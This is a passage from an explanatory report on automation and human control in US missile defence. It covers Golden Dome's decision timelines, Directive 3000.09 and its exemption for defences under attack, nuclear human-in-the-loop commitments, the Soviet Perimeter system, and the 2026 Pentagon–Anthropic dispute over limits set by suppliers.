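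They also write that published contract awards have paid for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for the rules that connect sensors to interceptors or a test to prove that those rules work. This may overstate the gap. *Gen. Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by April 2026 officials had formed a group of companies to work on command and control. The programme has since tested command software, but officials have published no results that show AI choosing targets correctly in a realistic attack.

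### How much time could AI save?

The main argument for AI is speed. In the earlier midcourse example, tracking and sorting took 8 minutes, which left people 7 minutes to decide. If better software cut the 8 minutes to 5, people would have 10 minutes. If it also reliably ruled out 10 of 20 objects as decoys, an officer examining the rest one at a time would have a minute for each instead of 21 seconds.

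Machine learning can help less in the boost phase. Against the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, interceptors based 500 kilometres away would arrive about 25 seconds too late, and AI could save at most the 15 seconds between detecting the launch and knowing where to aim. In practice it would save less, because sensors have to track a missile for a while before software can predict its path.

Firing orbital interceptors five seconds earlier at ten Hwasong-18s would reduce the constellation needed from 16,000 interceptors by about 1,500, based on the rough rule that halving the flying time quadruples the number needed. But a government that built the smaller constellation would need those five seconds for the interceptors' flight, so the people supervising the system would have no more time than before.

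## Who is allowed to decide, under current law and policy?

US policy already allows the software in many defensive weapons to choose targets and fire at them. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an American crew works mainly under this directive, the general law of war and its rules of engagement.

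### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version.

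Its categories depend on who selects the target. The examples in the last column apply them to missile defence.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, though software may find, track and rank targets | Patriot firing in semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, while an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | Patriot firing in automatic mode |
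| Other autonomous | Software, with nobody able to stop it in time | An orbiting interceptor that fires seconds after a launch and can't be recalled |

A weapon with an automatic mode counts as autonomous, even if its crew normally approves every shot. Golden Dome would therefore count as autonomous in peacetime too, because its managers intend it to have such a mode.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it, unless an exemption applies. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will stop or request an operator's input if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. An update can require a new review if it substantially changes the algorithms or responds to very different enemy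 countermeasures, so new software for an unfamiliar type of decoy might need one.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in last year's defence act, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### The exemption for defences under attack

Supervised defences don't need the senior review if they protect "installations with personnel", or crewed ships and vehicles, against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack sends more weapons than a defence can comfortably handle. The exemption covers only local defence with weapons that fire at objects, not people. A Phalanx gun on a destroyer and a Patriot battery guarding an air base both fit easily.

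The exemption is harder to apply to Golden Dome. A missile field or command post is plainly an installation with personnel, but a city is not obviously one. The exemption covers networked defences whose weapons are elsewhere, so a lawyer could argue that it applies to an orbiting interceptor that protects a base in Montana. It would be harder to call the defence local if the interception took place over China.

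To qualify for the exemption, the interceptor would also need effective supervision. If an officer had two minutes after it fired to cancel its flight, the Pentagon might reasonably class it as operator-supervised. Without that option, an interceptor that fired 45 seconds after a missile's launch would probably fall outside the exemption, whatever other controls its operators had.

A weapon outside the exemption would need a senior review but would not automatically be prohibited. An exempt weapon still needs a legal review, trained operators and realistic tests, and officials have to document why it is exempt.

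The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The directive sets no numerical threshold for this, so a lenient reviewer could approve Golden Dome on the basis of simulations and a handful of flights, while a strict one would struggle to approve it on evidence like the existing homeland defence's flight tests, which included only a narrow range of countermeasures.

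Under the directive, designers should also reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the weapon's objectives. They aren't required to avoid all risk by never firing. The directive leaves it to the officials who set the requirements and approve the system to decide how many mistaken shots are acceptable for each missile intercepted.

The directive is also hard to apply to a network, because it regulates weapon systems. In Golden Dome, an interceptor might do little more than fly where the command software sends it. Reviewers who examined each type of interceptor separately could miss the program that selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from detection to firing, as one weapon system. That would suit missile defence well, since the failures in earlier US tests of combined systems arose from how the parts worked together.

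### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

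The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly, but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Nobody knows how to demonstrate such robustness for a classifier that has never been trained or tested on an enemy's secret decoys.

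In a June letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would protect American troops from friendly fire. He warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing friendly fire, because such incidents could end American access to foreign bases. The concern fits the record of air defences. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a friendly Tornado jet, and an enemy who knew a system's criteria could try to make friendly aircraft match them.

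The Pentagon has continued to build up its autonomous forces. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star command for them at the end of September, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (C4ISRNET, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

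Compliance with guidance is uneven. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's responsible-AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

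Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to verify that a monitoring plan exists before they let the military field an autonomous weapon. If three of ten project officials can't say whether monitoring will happen, reviewers have good reason to ask whether a project has a plan.

International rules are unlikely to fill the gaps soon. In September, US and Russian diplomats removed two requirements from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, according to *Washington Post* reporting relayed by Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. One was that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and the other was that a person check certain targets that AI had identified. Countries had not yet agreed whether to negotiate a binding treaty.

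### Who decides that the threat has grown?

Guetlein's September plan calls for full human control in peacetime and more automation as a threat accelerates. The plan is not a rule, and it doesn't settle who may change the mode. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that no chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time available, but they object that Guetlein described a slider for the level of automation without saying who moves it. They also ask which engagements the system would not carry out, and how it would handle a track that could be either a launch or debris.

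Gopalaswamy and Dant also describe recent cases in which the decisions after detection went wrong, for different reasons. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. Langley had more than two weeks to decide, so it needed a person with clear authority more than automation. The next month, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Gopalaswamy and Dant treat this as a failure of discrimination, because the drone arrived while a friendly one was returning and nobody fired an interceptor. Clearer authority alone would not have enabled the base to distinguish the two drones.

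Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command, which runs civil defence, as a model. Its warnings can go out within seconds of a radar detection, without human approval, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have tested them in thousands of real launches. The comparison supports the case for written rules, but it doesn't justify trusting Golden Dome's rules as much. Launching an interceptor by mistake could send weapons towards a nuclear power, which is more dangerous than sending people to shelters unnecessarily. Golden Dome's rules also won't have been tested in thousands of real ICBM attacks.

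A written rule would have to specify what evidence justifies switching to automatic fire. On the earlier illustrative figures for calm times, almost all switches would be mistakes if the rule required only a serious alarm, and two in three would still be mistakes if it also required an independent sensor to agree.

The rule could instead depend on something other than sensors, such as a president's order during a political crisis. One faulty display could then not both remove people from the decision and supply the false targets. The order could also cover only certain launch areas and expire after a fixed number of hours unless the president renewed it.

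A surprise attack, however, would arrive while the defence was still in peacetime mode. This is a problem for Golden Dome, whose first stage is meant to stop a "decapitation" strike on the country's leaders. The problem is smaller for ground-based midcourse interceptors, whose crews may have several minutes to decide. Allowing even 30 seconds for human deliberation with interceptors in orbit would require a much larger constellation.

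Major General Mark Piper, a deputy director of operations at NORAD, seems to want more automation than Guetlein described. He has called for an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. If "respond" includes firing, nobody would have time to approve or stop the shot.

Responsibility may also be harder to assign when sensors and interceptors are networked. Lieutenant General John Rafferty commands Joint Task Force-Gold, which is preparing Golden Dome for operations. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* quotes him as saying that the network could use "any sensor, best shooter". The officer responsible for an interceptor might then rely on data from a sensor that another unit operates and understands better.

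In MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*, Guetlein says the programme shares its design with those who need it but not with the public, to avoid warning adversaries. Secrecy is sensible for the exact conditions that trigger automatic fire, because an enemy could imitate or avoid them. Officials could still publish who has the authority to change the mode, which would reveal much less to an attacker.

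### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

For nuclear weapons, several governments have promised more than "appropriate" human judgement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar commitment that year in a paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress added a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025.

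| Commitment | What it covers | What force it has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Informing and executing the president's decision | Policy that a later president can replace | Which actions are critical |
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Informing and executing their own nuclear decisions | A political promise without inspections | Other nuclear powers |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement by two leaders | Warning, advice and execution |
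| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty attached | Advice before the decision |

A computer that launched missiles by itself would breach all four commitments. It would comply with the Biden-Xi statement, though, if it gave a president a false picture of an attack and left the president to order the launch. The two 2022 commitments also cover the steps that inform a decision, but even they would allow software to produce the warning if people took part in checking it.

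Officers were able to reject the 1979 alarm because they had separate sensor data and a few minutes to read it. None of the commitments guarantees that data or time. If the officers had believed the simulated attack on their screens and advised a launch, the decision would still formally have been under human control.

The commitments also do not limit automatic defensive fire, because an interceptor without a nuclear warhead is not a nuclear weapon. A state could keep every commitment in the table and still let software launch dozens of interceptors that another nuclear power might mistake for an attack.

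### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and was meant to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*.

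On their account, the high command would activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether its links to the high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast launch orders to them.

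People therefore took the final step of launching, although the machine helped determine whether they had the authority to do so. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In some other descriptions, the system could launch without the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but Russia has not published enough to establish how automated it is now.

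Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States should consider its own automated response system because faster weapons were shortening a president's time to decide.

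The argument for such a system is strongest when the alternative is launch on warning. A system that waits for explosions would not have responded to any of the four false alarms described earlier, because none involved an explosion. It also removes an attacker's hope of escaping retaliation by killing the leaders first.

But the system would still be acting on a model of the world. Suppose it is active during a crisis and launches only if three conditions are met, each with a 1 percent chance of being met by mistake. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a single event meets all three conditions, such as an accidental nuclear explosion that cuts communications, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Sensors that detect an explosion also may not be able to tell who caused it, so a fully automatic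 system might retaliate against the wrong country.

Officers in the bunker could in principle refuse to launch, but they would have little independent information and might have trained for years to carry out the order. Removing them would make retaliation more certain only when they would have refused, including when the order was a mistake. A state that wants assured retaliation can get much of the same benefit from submarines at sea and a clear line of succession, without relying on a machine to determine whether a war has begun.

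### Can a supplier set limits?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product. A Pentagon order called for vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a C4ISRNET headline.

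The dispute was about only some military work. According to Fakti.bg, the *Washington Post* reported that US forces used Anthropic's AI in finding and destroying nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

The June memorandum turns the government's position into policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the termination rule is largely considered a response to the legal battle with Anthropic. It adds that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command,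 not with outside regulators.

The government has a strong practical argument for controlling the models used in missile defence. If a supplier could switch off a model that the command software depended on, that company's decision or technical fault could disable every interceptor at once. Control over updates also matters, because an unannounced change to the model would weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

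The case for letting suppliers limit how their models are used is that "any lawful use" excludes little. Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A contract is one of the few ways someone outside the government can insist on a restriction, and the supplier may know more than the buyer about when its model fails. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and a restriction that suits peacetime could have unforeseen effects during an attack.

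Any restriction would also need careful wording because, as Just Security points out, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Under the Pentagon's definition, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even though its crew can stop it, so it is unclear whether a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would cover it. A language model that only ranked options for an officer would probably fall outside such a ban, even if the officer had ten seconds to decide and always accepted the first option.
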